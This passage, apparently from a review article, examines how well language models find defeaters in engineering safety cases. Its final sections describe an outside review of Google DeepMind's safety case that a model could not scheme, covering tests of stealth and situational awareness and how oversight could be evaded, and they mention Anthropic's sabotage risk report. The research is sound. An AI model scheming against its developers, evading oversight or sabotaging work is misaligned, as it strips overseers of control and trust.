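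The two sides still disagree about whether people find more defeaters, or judge them better, when they write in one form or the other. No published data seem to settle this. Bloomfield and colleagues argue from logic and report no experiment. The CERN study tested only one form. The QNX figures suggest that asking people for doubts helps, but both sides already recommend that.

Rees argues in *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation* that a proper comparison is difficult partly because very few large safety cases are public. The CERN argument is public, and researchers have already used it to test language models. A second team could write a positive argument from the same CERN documents, with the same amount of time and the same instruction to look for doubts. Engineers could then judge both sets of defeaters without knowing which team wrote them.

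## How many known defeaters do language models find again?

In a rediscovery test, researchers take a safety case with known defeaters, hide the defeaters from a language model, show it the claims and count how many of the defeaters it proposes. In the main test of this kind, from 2024, GPT-3.5 fully matched slightly more than half of the hidden defeaters and at least partly matched 86%. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The task was also quite different from reviewing a safety case.

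### One bare claim at a time

Gohar and Lutz, working with Michael Hunter and Myra Cohen, took their known defeaters from two arguments. The Large Hadron Collider argument, written by Critical Systems Labs, contained 61 claims with 103 defeaters. The researchers' own group had recently written the other argument, about a drone's battery. It had six claims, and a member of the group who knew the field independently listed 20 defeaters for them.

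The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each claim in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They gave it no example of a good answer and no documents about the system, so it couldn't look up how a part of the collider works or see what evidence supported the claim. It could only use general knowledge to suggest what might make such a claim false.

Two of the researchers separately compared the answers with the known defeaters and marked each known defeater as a complete match, a partial match or no match. They then discussed their marks and recorded a match as partial if they still disagreed about whether it was complete or partial. They discarded one instance in which one of them saw a match and the other saw none.

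In both sets, GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. Agreement between the two researchers was high (Cohen's kappa was 0.81), but they report calculating kappa after their discussion, so it may reflect marks they had already reconciled.

People also agree more easily on whether two sentences express the same doubt than on whether a doubt is good. Two experts rated model-written defeaters for the collider on what was wrong, where and why, and Rohlinger and colleagues calculated three kappas of only 0.15 to 0.33.

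### Is recall 50% or 86%?

Gohar and Lutz counted 17 misses. That is 14% of the 123 known defeaters, so GPT-3.5 at least partly matched the other 86%. Since more than a third were only partial matches, complete matches can't have exceeded about 53%. Recall therefore depends heavily on how one counts a partial match:

| How a partial match counts | Recall |
|---|---|
| As a miss | 50–53% |
| As half a find | 68–70% |
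| As a find | 86% |

The most generous figure makes sense if an expert reads the output. In an example from Gohar and Lutz, the known defeater is "Unless there are incorrect readings", and GPT-3.5 produced the narrower suggestion that the sensors might be badly calibrated. An engineer who read that suggestion would probably go on to ask what else could make the readings wrong. If nobody will develop the suggestions further, the strict figure is the better one to use.

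Gohar and Lutz don't report precision, or how many defeaters GPT-3.5 proposed in total. The prompt asked for "all the unique defeaters", which encourages long lists, and the collider claims had an average of only 1.7 known defeaters each. If the model had proposed ten for every collider claim, an engineer would have had to read 610 proposals, and at least 500 of them would not have been known defeaters. Some of those might be valid, but Gohar and Lutz mention that the output included redundant and far-fetched defeaters, such as ones about budget constraints.

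The test also used only one version of one model. The researchers acknowledge that a language model can answer the same question slightly differently each time, but they don't report how much the score would vary between runs.

### What GPT-3.5 missed

Some of the 17 missed defeaters required knowledge of the system that the researchers hadn't given the model. Gohar and Lutz also noticed that GPT-3.5 struggled with defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption, though they don't say how many of the 17 were of this kind.

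The example concerns the collider's "beam permit", a signal that allows the beams to keep circulating. When the permit is lost, the protection system dumps the beams. The controllers check the permit by monitoring a 10 MHz signal in two loops. The claim is that they won't trigger a dump unless they detect that this signal has disappeared from one of the loops.

The human analysts had asked whether 10 MHz is the right signal to monitor. A similar high-frequency signal might make the controllers register the permit as still in force when it wasn't, and the beams would keep circulating when they should have been dumped. None of the defeaters GPT-3.5 generated concerned the choice of signal.

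Gohar and Lutz suggest giving the model outside sources of knowledge, which would probably help with the misses that depended on facts about the system. It might help less with the beam permit, because a design document would presumably describe the 10 MHz signal as the one to monitor, and the model would still have to check whether the designers were right.

### Knowing the notation is not the same as finding defeaters

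GPT-4 Turbo got excellent marks in a quiz about eliminative argumentation and mediocre ones when it had to produce defeaters for real arguments.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) first quizzed the model with 22 questions. Eight were about the structure of the notation, seven were about how to word each element, and seven asked for made-up examples. Two researchers rated every answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which the team compares to an A at university. The model did best on structure (1.13) and worst on wording (1.78).

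Khakzad Shahandashti's (2024) master's thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, lists all the questions, and some of them contain their own answers. For example, the question about how to structure a rebutting defeater includes the answer that it is a predicate associated with a claim and preceded by "Unless". The questions about undercutting and undermining defeaters also include their answers.

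The made-up examples were also easy, because the model could choose a claim for which it already had a defeater and didn't have to find a weakness in someone else's argument. For example, it offered the claim that a bridge supports a load of 50 tons, with the defeater "Unless the material fatigue is greater than expected."

Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues did ask for that in their follow-up, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*. They took eight fragments of the collider argument at random and added one from a Canadian air traffic control system. The nine fragments had 20 known defeaters in total. In the prompt, they explained the notation and told the model to go through the argument one element at a time.

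The team tried four versions of the prompt, with or without a worked example (about a light that won't turn on) and with or without background information on the system. A program then compared the output with the known defeaters on text similarity, shared runs of words, and a measure meant to capture similarity of meaning. Two assessors also rated how reasonable the defeaters were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

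| Prompt | Similar text | Shared words | Similar meaning | Assessors' rating (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no background | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Example and background | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

None of these figures measures recall, the share of the 20 known defeaters that the model found. The similarity scores are also a poor guide to quality. The prompt with neither an example nor background scored highest for text similarity, yet the assessors considered its defeaters close to unreasonable.

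This can happen because two sentences can share nearly all their words but raise different doubts. "Unless the magnet loses its power supply" and "Unless the magnet loses its cooling supply" differ by one word, but an engineer would investigate them separately. The measures also give different scores. For one fragment with background only, Khakzad Shahandashti reports 0.07 for similar text and 0.74 for similar meaning.

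Background information improved the assessors' ratings when there was no example and worsened them when there was one. It lowered the scores for similarity of text and meaning in both cases. Khakzad Shahandashti suggests that the background may have been badly structured. Chance could also explain some of the pattern, since there were only nine fragments and two assessors, so the results are weak evidence against giving a model documents about the system.

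The paper reports a kappa of 0.54 for agreement between the two assessors. The thesis, which has the same average ratings, reports 0.89 on a different measure, Kendall's rank correlation. Both figures can be right, because if one assessor is always a little harsher than the other, they will rank the defeaters in the same order but often give different scores.

### Which of NASA's objections hold?

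Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments. Seven proposed having a model write arguments, six proposed having it generate defeaters, and four wanted it to translate parts of an argument into a formal language (some proposed more than one use). Twelve gave better results as a reason for using a model and six gave lower cost, but only eight described a study of how well it worked. Graydon and Lehman sort these studies into three kinds:

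- Knowledge checks quiz the model about a notation.
- Replication checks test whether the model can reproduce something that people have already written, such as a list of defeaters.
- Comparative studies test which model or prompt comes closest to such a human-written baseline.

They conclude that none of this work had shown that the tools are effective, and that the tools remain experimental. Some of their objections fit the defeater studies better than others do.

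**The model may have seen the answers.** This objection is strongest against the quiz because, even when a question doesn't give the answer away, the rules of the notation are in manuals anyone can read online.

The same concern applies to the second GPT-4 Turbo study. Both source arguments appeared in 2023, and Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the material may have been in the model's training data. They say they converted the fragments to another format, so the model wouldn't have seen most of them in that form. But changing labels and layout leaves the wording of the claims largely intact, and a model could still associate a claim with its published defeaters. However, the assessors' ratings were so poor that memory can't have helped much.

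Graydon and Lehman apply this objection to replication checks in general, but it is weaker against Gohar and Lutz's test. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, about two years before the collider argument appeared, and the battery argument was new. Older public documents about the collider may well have been in the training data, but they would have helped the model in a more legitimate way, much as they helped the people who wrote the argument.

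The battery argument is small, with only six claims. The collider argument is large and covers a real machine, but neither study had a model read all of it. GPT-3.5 received isolated claims, and GPT-4 Turbo received fragments with one to four known defeaters each. The results therefore don't show whether either model could find a contradiction between two distant parts of a safety case.

**None of the defeater studies compared the model with a realistic alternative.** Even a very short checklist might do quite well. By a rough count, four items (lost power, lost signal, late response and damaged part) cover about 12 of the 20 known defeaters in the GPT-4 Turbo study.

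An engineer given only that list and the claims might have matched many of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 matched. Without comparing GPT-3.5 to such an engineer, it is hard to say whether 86% is impressive.

Graydon and Lehman note that published examples of defeaters are sometimes just equipment failures, such as a power failure. A hazard analysis such as FMEA is supposed to find those anyway. They ask whether a search for defeaters would add to that analysis or replace it, and at what cost. If the search mostly repeats the analysis, a technique could score high recall without finding anything new to the engineers. The beam-permit defeater, the one GPT-3.5 missed, is different because it can matter even when nothing breaks.

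Graydon and Lehman's last objection is that an engineer who uses a language model has to supervise its output, which is a different job from thinking of defeaters, and nobody knows how well engineers do it. Engineers may take shortcuts because the list already looks complete. Graydon and Lehman want experiments on the engineer and the model working together, since an organisation depends on their combined performance, which none of the rediscovery studies measured.

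Graydon and Lehman also argue more generally that language models produce text without regard for its truth, so we should expect them to do poorly on unusual cases. Their argument is a reason to check the output, but it isn't evidence of how many defeaters a model will find. A model can be useful even if many of its suggestions are wrong, provided that checking them takes little enough effort.

### Planting a flaw that nobody has published

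Researchers can avoid the problem of published answers by creating new flaws. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with 133 papers from artificial intelligence conferences. They used a language model to damage the reasoning in each paper in up to three ways:

- They overstated a finding, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause or by deleting the conditions under which the finding holds.
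- They added a result to a conclusion that no experiment in the paper supported.
- They weakened or reversed a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion drawn from it.

The equivalent in the drone's safety case would be to change "the battery lasts eight minutes in light wind" to "the battery lasts eight minutes" and leave the test report unchanged. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to compare the claim with the evidence. In the GPT-3.5 test, the model had no evidence to compare and only had to list ways the claim might be false.

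Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless versions of each paper by changing the spelling, layout or sentence structure. They had 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones. They ran the papers through 12 automatic reviewers. Most were general models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, prompted to write a review, and the others were systems built for reviewing papers.

If a reviewer detected the damage, its review should have become more critical. Dycke and Gurevych measured how much each review discussed soundness, what share of its comments were positive and what overall score it gave. For all 12 reviewers, damaged reasoning had no significantly greater effect on any of these measures than harmless edits did.

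They checked their method with an artificial reviewer that always added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. The method detected this easily, with a gap between damaged and harmless versions of 1.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the best real reviewer. Human annotators who checked a sample of the edits judged that about 90% of them made the paper less sound, so edits that did no damage can't explain the small gap for real reviewers.

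However, the paper's measurements don't fully support its title. Dycke and Gurevych didn't count how often a review mentioned the planted flaw, so a reviewer that replaced one criticism with another, or caught one flaw in ten, might have shown no significant change. The reviews also varied after harmless edits alone. The share of distinct points common to the original and new reviews ranged from 27% to 57%, depending on the reviewer, and that much noise can hide a small effect.

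The prompts asked for a general review, whereas GPT-3.5 was told to look only for defeaters. A model that overlooks faulty reasoning in a general review might find it if asked about the step directly. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that can list doubts about a claim will also notice when the evidence doesn't support it.

Dycke and Gurevych think earlier studies had better results, such as GPT-4o-mini finding around 40% of errors, because of the type of error involved. A model can spot some of those errors, such as a mistake in a standard formula, from memory with little reasoning. Power failures and miscalibrated sensors may be similarly easy to recall.

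### Have newer models done better?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models from 2025 or 2026 can rediscover known defeaters in safety cases. The closest study is by Yu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review whole assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing.

The models followed the four-stage GSN review procedure, which ends with a search for defeaters. Each model also rated the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Some reviews contained invented problems or were too generic to help the people who wrote the case, and Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

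These scores measure the quality of the reviews, not the share of known defeaters that each model found. A coherent and useful review can still miss the most serious flaw.

Tests outside safety cases suggest that newer models are much better at noticing planted flaws. In the 2026 tests by Litvak and by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could catch more than 60% of the planted errors. These tests counted individual errors, so they aren't directly comparable with Dycke and Gurevych's. But given their results, the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are probably a poor guide to what current models miss.

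Repeating the 2024 test with a current model wouldn't settle the matter. The collider argument has been public since 2023, and Gohar and Lutz put the battery argument and its 20 defeaters online with their paper. A current model may have been trained on both, so the objection about published answers, which was weak against the original test, would be serious for a repeat.

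## Are the new defeaters that language models propose any good?

A rediscovery test can't measure whether new defeaters are good, so someone who knows the system has to judge them. In the main study that did this, the developers of two industrial safety cases confirmed a quarter of what GPT-4 proposed.

### What the developers confirmed

This study, by Viger and colleagues, covered 171 defeaters for the Large Hadron Collider argument and an argument about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Each defeater was supposed to include a description of the problem, its location in the argument and why it mattered.

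About 52% of the defeaters (89) did all three concretely. About 5% (9) were beyond repair, for instance because they were incoherent or unrelated to the argument. The developers confirmed 25% (about 43) as reasonable doubts or errors.

All three percentages are shares of the generated defeaters, so we can compare them. Even if every confirmed defeater was concrete, about 46 others were concrete but unconfirmed. People who know the system can therefore remain unconvinced by a defeater that specifies exactly what is wrong, where and why.

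A sensible defeater can also miss full marks. One defeater for the collider was that the argument relies entirely on the beam loss monitors to detect stray particles. In the example as Rohlinger and colleagues reproduce it, this defeater got full marks for what and where, but its explanation of why was rated only "generic", so it presumably isn't among the 52%. Yet the doubt was sensible, though not new, since Critical Systems Labs had raised it with CERN in 2011.

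The 25% isn't directly comparable with the 100% precision of the defeaters that people wrote for the collider, because those only had to be relevant. The collider argument also already contained them when GPT-4 worked on it, so people had already raised many of the best doubts. The 25% combines errors in the argument, which need correcting, with reasonable doubts, which may be less valuable to find because they may have easy answers.

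The judges weren't entirely independent either. Two of the paper's seven authors, Diemert and Joyce, work at Critical Systems Labs, which wrote the collider argument and has since added defeater generation to the software it sells. The firm therefore has reasons both to reject doubts about its own work and to find the tool useful.

### Eight practitioners try the tool

In a separate study, which Viger summarised in his 2025 talk, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. They found the defeaters clear, concise and easy to review, and thought the tool especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass.

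The 32% is a share of the defeaters generated in this second study, not of the 171, and it isn't quite a measure of precision. It could be too low as one, because practitioners had no reason to add a defeater if they had already written down the same doubt, so some of the other 68% may have been valid duplicates. It could also be too high, because the practitioners decided what was worth adding, and a defeater that seemed plausible to them might have proved unfounded when investigated.

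People and the model also had unique finds, about 23% for people and 30% for the model. Viger's talk doesn't say what these are shares of, and there are at least three possibilities:

- If both are shares of all the distinct defeaters in the study, people and the model both found the remaining 47%. People then found 70% of the total and the model found 77%.
- If 23% is a share of the people's defeaters and 30% is a share of the model's, people found about 75% of the total and the model found about 83%.
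- If 30% is a share of everything the model generated, it is nearly as large as the 32% that practitioners added. It would then show how much of the output was new to them, but not how much of the total the model found.

On the first two readings, the model found slightly more defeaters than the people did, and each found many that the other missed. But a second person might have added as many as the model. Of the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found, 42% were found only by one reviewer and 40% only by the other. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, and a second expert costs far more than a language model. Even so, the practitioner study would have been a better test of the model if some of the eight participants had worked with a colleague instead.

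### Does a bad defeater cost only time?

Viger argues that it is unusually safe to ask a language model for defeaters, because a mistaken one leads at worst to too much caution. Suppose an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers that it is, thanks to the infrared sensors. If the car has no infrared sensors and the engineer doesn't notice, the mistake creates false confidence. If the model instead proposes the defeater that the infrared sensors might fog up, the mistake creates only false doubt, which goes away when the engineer looks into it and finds that the car has no such sensors.

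Most single false defeaters are harmless, but some can lead engineers to make safety changes that introduce new hazards. For example, if an engineer believes a false defeater about the drone's battery and adds a second battery, the extra weight may make the drone harder to control in wind.

Sorting the proposed defeaters may not take too long. If checking each one takes ten minutes, checking 171 takes 28.5 hours, or about 40 minutes for each one the developers confirmed. The collider team spent nearly a day per defeater, although that included building the rest of the argument. But ten minutes is an assumption. An engineer can dismiss an incoherent defeater in seconds, while a question about whether a sensor drifts in the cold may need a laboratory test. The practitioners' opinion that the defeaters were easy to review is encouraging, but it isn't a measurement of time. Graydon and Lehman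 doubt that the model saves much effort, because thinking is the hard part of the work and the model mostly saves typing.

Invalid defeaters can also create a safety problem. A reviewer with a fixed deadline who spends a day on them has one day less to find real gaps, such as an argument that never mentions wind. And a reviewer who has just rejected three defeaters in a row may reject the fourth too quickly.

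The weakest part of Viger's argument is that it considers defeaters one at a time. A long list of doubts can create false confidence because it suggests a thorough search. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, describes a small trial that shows how this could happen. He gave ChatGPT and Gemini Pro the report of an engineering project called Hardens and asked them to extract its claims and identify defeaters. Both produced similar core risks, such as faulty tools, incomplete requirements and human error. Neither produced the defeater that Bloomfield considered key, although they found the general class it belonged to.

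Bloomfield knew what was missing because he had his own view of the project. A reviewer without one might have seen the general class of defeater on the list and assumed nothing was missing.

He also used the overlap between the two models' lists to estimate how many defeaters both had missed. With about 40 defeaters on the list, he estimated that there were about 70 in total, but he calls this number speculative and not meaningful. If anything, it is probably too low, because models trained on similar text will tend to find and miss the same defeaters.

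Bloomfield also worries that if a model searches for defeaters, engineers could end up with an equally good list but a poorer understanding of their own system. The difficulty of the search may be part of its value, because people who struggle to work out what could be wrong with an argument come to understand the system, and regulators want to see that understanding. He lists reduced scrutiny and the displacement of real thinking among the drawbacks, and calls the process "somewhat addictive". But he also found that a dialogue with the models helped him understand, and that using two models gave him a useful second opinion.

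These are the observations of one experienced person. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety engineers think less when a model supplies the doubts. An experiment could have engineers review a safety case with or without a generated list, and count how many defeaters they find that aren't on the list. Until then, it seems sensible for reviewers to write down their own doubts before reading the model's, as with checklists.

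### Language models as reviewers of whole safety cases

Yu and colleagues had each of their four models review four complete assurance cases, using three prompts and running each combination five times. Each stage of the GSN procedure had a separate review, which made 960 reviews in total. The cases were small, and the largest in the study had 76 elements, compared with 506 in the collider argument.

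One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures. Informativeness is how concretely the review explains the problems and possible fixes. Coherence is how free it is of invented or nonsensical statements. Usefulness is how much it would help the person who wrote the case. The table gives the average ratings for the stage in which the models looked for defeaters, when they were given the prompt with step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

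| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The reviews were rated almost perfectly informative but only moderately useful. Viger's figures show a similar gap between how many defeaters were concrete and how many were confirmed. Models seem to have got better at writing well-formed objections sooner than at picking out the important ones. Instructions made the reviews much more useful. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's usefulness rating at this stage was 4.55, close to the worst possible.

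Some of the new defeaters were good. In the safety case for a pump that gives patients painkillers, the claim that the risk of overinfusion (too much of the drug) is mitigated has no supporting argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. In a case about self-driving software, it flagged that two claims, one about design and one about operation, relied on the same test logs, which might not cover both. This concern is specific and reasonable, although the model didn't have the logs it needed to check it.

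The misses are more surprising because many were easy to catch. In the pump's safety case, several pairs of claims have the same label by mistake. A very simple program could find all of these duplicates every time. GPT-4.1 found them all in one review, but the models couldn't do so consistently. The models also overlooked some claims that had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the opposite mistake with two claims both labelled G3, reporting that neither had any evidence when one did.

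Models also proposed defeaters about documents they hadn't received. If a safety case cites a test report but the model gets only the safety case, it may flag the evidence as inadequate. The engineers have the report, so for them this is a false alarm. Giving the model the supporting documents would prevent some of these false alarms and let it check whether the evidence supports the claim.

The models disagreed about how good the cases were. Their average ratings were all fairly close to 3 on the five-point scale, but their agreement was roughly at chance level. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. An organisation that used one of these models to decide whether a safety case was good enough might have got a different answer if it had used another model.

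One person rated all the reviews, so we don't know whether someone else would have rated them similarly. Current models may well propose better defeaters and overlook fewer duplicates, but someone would still have to decide which defeaters are good.

### Can a classifier replace the human judges?

Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed the ratings from Viger's first study, counting 172 defeaters instead of 171. The two reviewers had scored each defeater's what, where and why from 0 to 2. They agreed on both the what and why scores for only 71 defeaters (41%).

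In both arguments, the reviewers agreed most about where the problem lay, with a kappa of 0.44 for the cruise control and 0.33 for the collider. They agreed less about what was wrong (0.38 and 0.17) and least about why it mattered (−0.02 and 0.15). This makes sense, because a reviewer can check where a defeater belongs by looking at the diagram, but has to judge whether the reason is any good. The disagreement also makes the 52% less reliable, because whether a defeater counts as concrete on all three points depends on which reviewer's scores one uses.

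Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the scoring instead. An older language model called BERT turns each defeater into 768 numbers that roughly represent its meaning. The program also measures how similar the defeater is to the claim it refers to, to the chain of claims above it and to the whole argument. A classifier then learns to predict the score from these numbers and similarities. The researchers trained it mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike, 32 from the cruise control and 42 from the collider, along with some artificial examples. They tested it on 92 others, on which the reviewers had mostly disagreed.

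They report an average F1 of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision and recall measure how well the classifier assigns scores, not how well it finds defeaters. Suppose a reviewer gives 60 defeaters a score of 2. The classifier gives 50 defeaters a 2, and 40 of these are among the reviewer's 60. Precision is 40/50 (80%), recall is 40/60 (67%) and F1 is 0.73. Rohlinger and colleagues calculate F1 for each score and average the results, giving more weight to more common scores.

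The classifier reached an F1 of 0.84 when compared with both reviewers together, but it did much worse against either reviewer alone.

| Part of the defeater | Both reviewers together | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, what | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Cruise control, why | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Collider, what | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Collider, why | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
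| Average | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Rohlinger and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the joint score. Judging by the figures, a prediction seems to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer. That would make the test very easy, because when one reviewer gives a 1 and the other gives a 2, any prediction other than 0 matches one of them.

It was easy to match at least one reviewer on the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters. The published counts and kappa imply that both reviewers gave a 1 to only 2 of the 42 reasons in the test, so a rule that always answered 2 would have matched at least one reviewer on the other 40 (95%). The classifier nearly followed that rule, giving a 2 to 40 of the 42.

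Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier improved agreement by about 40%. The two reviewers had a kappa of −0.50 with each other on the reasons for the cruise-control defeaters, while the classifier had −0.09 with one and 0.10 with the other. But the reviewers' kappa was so low because the researchers had picked out the defeaters the reviewers disagreed on. A classifier that always answered 2 would have had a kappa of 0 with each reviewer, which is about as good. The actual classifier did clearly better than that only on what was wrong with the cruise control, where its kappa was 0.34 with both reviewers.

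A classifier trained on expert consensus can learn what the clear cases have in common. It might be useful for filtering out defeaters that are vague or don't refer to anything in the argument. It will always give the same defeater the same score, but that score may still be wrong. When two experts disagree about a defeater, there is no agreed answer to test the classifier against, so we can't confirm that it settled the dispute correctly. Experts who agree may also share a mistake, which the classifier will learn.

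The scores it learns also measure how well a defeater is expressed, not whether it is true. It would be better to predict the developers' verdicts on which defeaters were reasonable doubts or errors, but with only about 43 confirmed defeaters, there would be very little to learn from. Similarity to the existing argument could also be misleading. If the drone's safety case never mentions wind, a defeater about wind will resemble the case less than yet another defeater about the battery monitor would.

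## What did outside reviewers find in a safety case for a frontier AI model?

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its AI model couldn't scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developers). They listed 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already acknowledged. No second team reviewed the same safety case, so we can't tell how many defeaters the reviewers missed.

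### The safety case and its reviewers

The top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if it had aims its developers didn't want. The argument was that, to cause severe harm under ordinary human oversight, a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Such awareness means that the model knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. Five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness suggested that the model had neither ability, although the argument needed it to lack only one.

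*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that Stephen Barrett supervised. The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method that another member, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. Between them, the reviewers knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case.

The reviewers worked from public documents, which didn't make clear whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. They listed 14 possible purposes and chose to hold the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case. Some of their objections, such as that the safety case had unresolved defeaters, would matter less for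 a research paper, because researchers routinely publish work with open problems.

### What each step produced

The team first studied the CAE notation and Assurance 2.0. Each member then read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. A structured six-week review followed.

| Step | Main result |
|---|---|
| Examine the scope | No clear definition of severe harm, of the system or of where it would operate |
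| Model the system | An 11-part model, of which the tests mainly covered one part, the language model itself |
| Look for routes to harm | Four classes of route, some of which need neither stealth nor situational awareness |
| Check against the rules of CAE | Seven kinds of breach |
| Check the logic, element by element | 20 defeaters |
| Read the cited sources | Weak support for two key assumptions |
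| Weigh the test results | Moderate support for a narrow claim, weak support for the broad one |
| Build counter-arguments | Three arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion |

The check against the rules found an incomplete top claim, undefined terms, unresolved defeaters and steps with no stated justification. Google DeepMind had also attached evidence directly to claims without explaining why it supported them. An author could fix some of these flaws by adding a definition or a sentence, without running another test.

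However, one breach of the rules pointed to a deeper problem with the claim that a model is safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. CAE guidance discourages such "either/or" arguments because a conclusion often needs both halves. Following this guidance, the reviewers recorded two defeaters: a model with only stealth might still cause severe harm, and so might a model with only situational awareness.

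Those two defeaters are on the list from the element-by-element check, in which two reviewers took separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The full list is in an appendix to the review, and the next table sorts it by the part of the argument each defeater challenges.

| Part of the argument | Already acknowledged by Google DeepMind | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
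| The top claim | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Severe harm would require both abilities | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| The tests show that the model lacks them | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **20** |

The new defeater about the top claim is that the claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument addresses only scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Another new defeater is that the deployed system may supply information or access that the safety case assumes the model would have to obtain itself. A third is that the evidence doesn't show expert consensus on how much situational awareness a model needs to cause severe harm.

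Three of the ten new defeaters are the same objection applied to different claims, that the deployed system may make up for what the model lacks. The new defeaters also include the objection that the pass mark for a set of tests was arbitrary, although the reviewers elsewhere quote Google DeepMind's own description of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". One of the ten acknowledged defeaters is also a repeat.

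The two reviewers examined separate branches of the argument, so the overlap between their findings can't be used to estimate what both missed. The review could have measured recall against Google DeepMind's own defeaters if someone had removed them from the paper first, but the reviewers read them alongside the argument. The reviewers recommend that others judge which parts of a safety case are weakest before reading the developer's opinion.

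### Checking the evidence

The reviewers found some defeaters only by reading the sources. Google DeepMind cited two sources for an "expert consensus" that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. One supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but sets no minimum level. The other also describes failures that need no situational awareness. For the assumption that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, the diagram referred to "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an analogy to human employees.

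The reviewers also found that nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests were versions of one task, so they counted about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the safety case and two gave weak evidence against it.

Overall, the reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model does poorly at the specific behaviours tested. They found only weak support for the claim that the model would lack the two abilities in real use. They gave these judgements in words because they thought any probabilities would be too subjective.

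One of the three counter-arguments is that the safety case offered no assurance about the organisation, such as who controls changes and who can stop a deployment. Established safety industries expect this as well as product tests. A reviewer who only questions each box in a diagram could easily overlook the gap, because no box covers the organisation.

### Did the structured steps add much to a first reading?

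The reviewers report that many of their later findings were already in their pooled notes from the first reading. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more. The reviewers don't report how many doubts each person recorded, so we can't calculate what share of the final list came from the first reading. That reading also wasn't fully unaided, because the team had just studied the method.

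The team never developed some significant points from the first reading. One was that the safety case addresses whether a model is able to scheme but not whether it is inclined to. Another was that it treats this ability as all or nothing. This is some evidence that a structured review can lose good doubts as well as add them, much as the meetings in Porter and Votta's experiments did.

The four person-months come to roughly 80 working days, or about eight days for each new defeater on the list. That overstates the time spent finding them, because the team also modelled the system, traced routes to harm and wrote recommendations for future reviews.

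Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a reply, so only the reviewers who proposed the new defeaters have judged them. The reviewers also didn't rate the 20 defeaters by severity.

A defeater's severity can also depend on the rest of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* builds on Google DeepMind's safety case and considers the defeaters inherited from it. It concludes that many would be fatal to an argument based only on the model's inability, but less damaging to its own version, which relies heavily on controls and other safeguards.

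### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which resemble safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was very little risk of the company's models autonomously taking harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published itemised objections to this report and two others.

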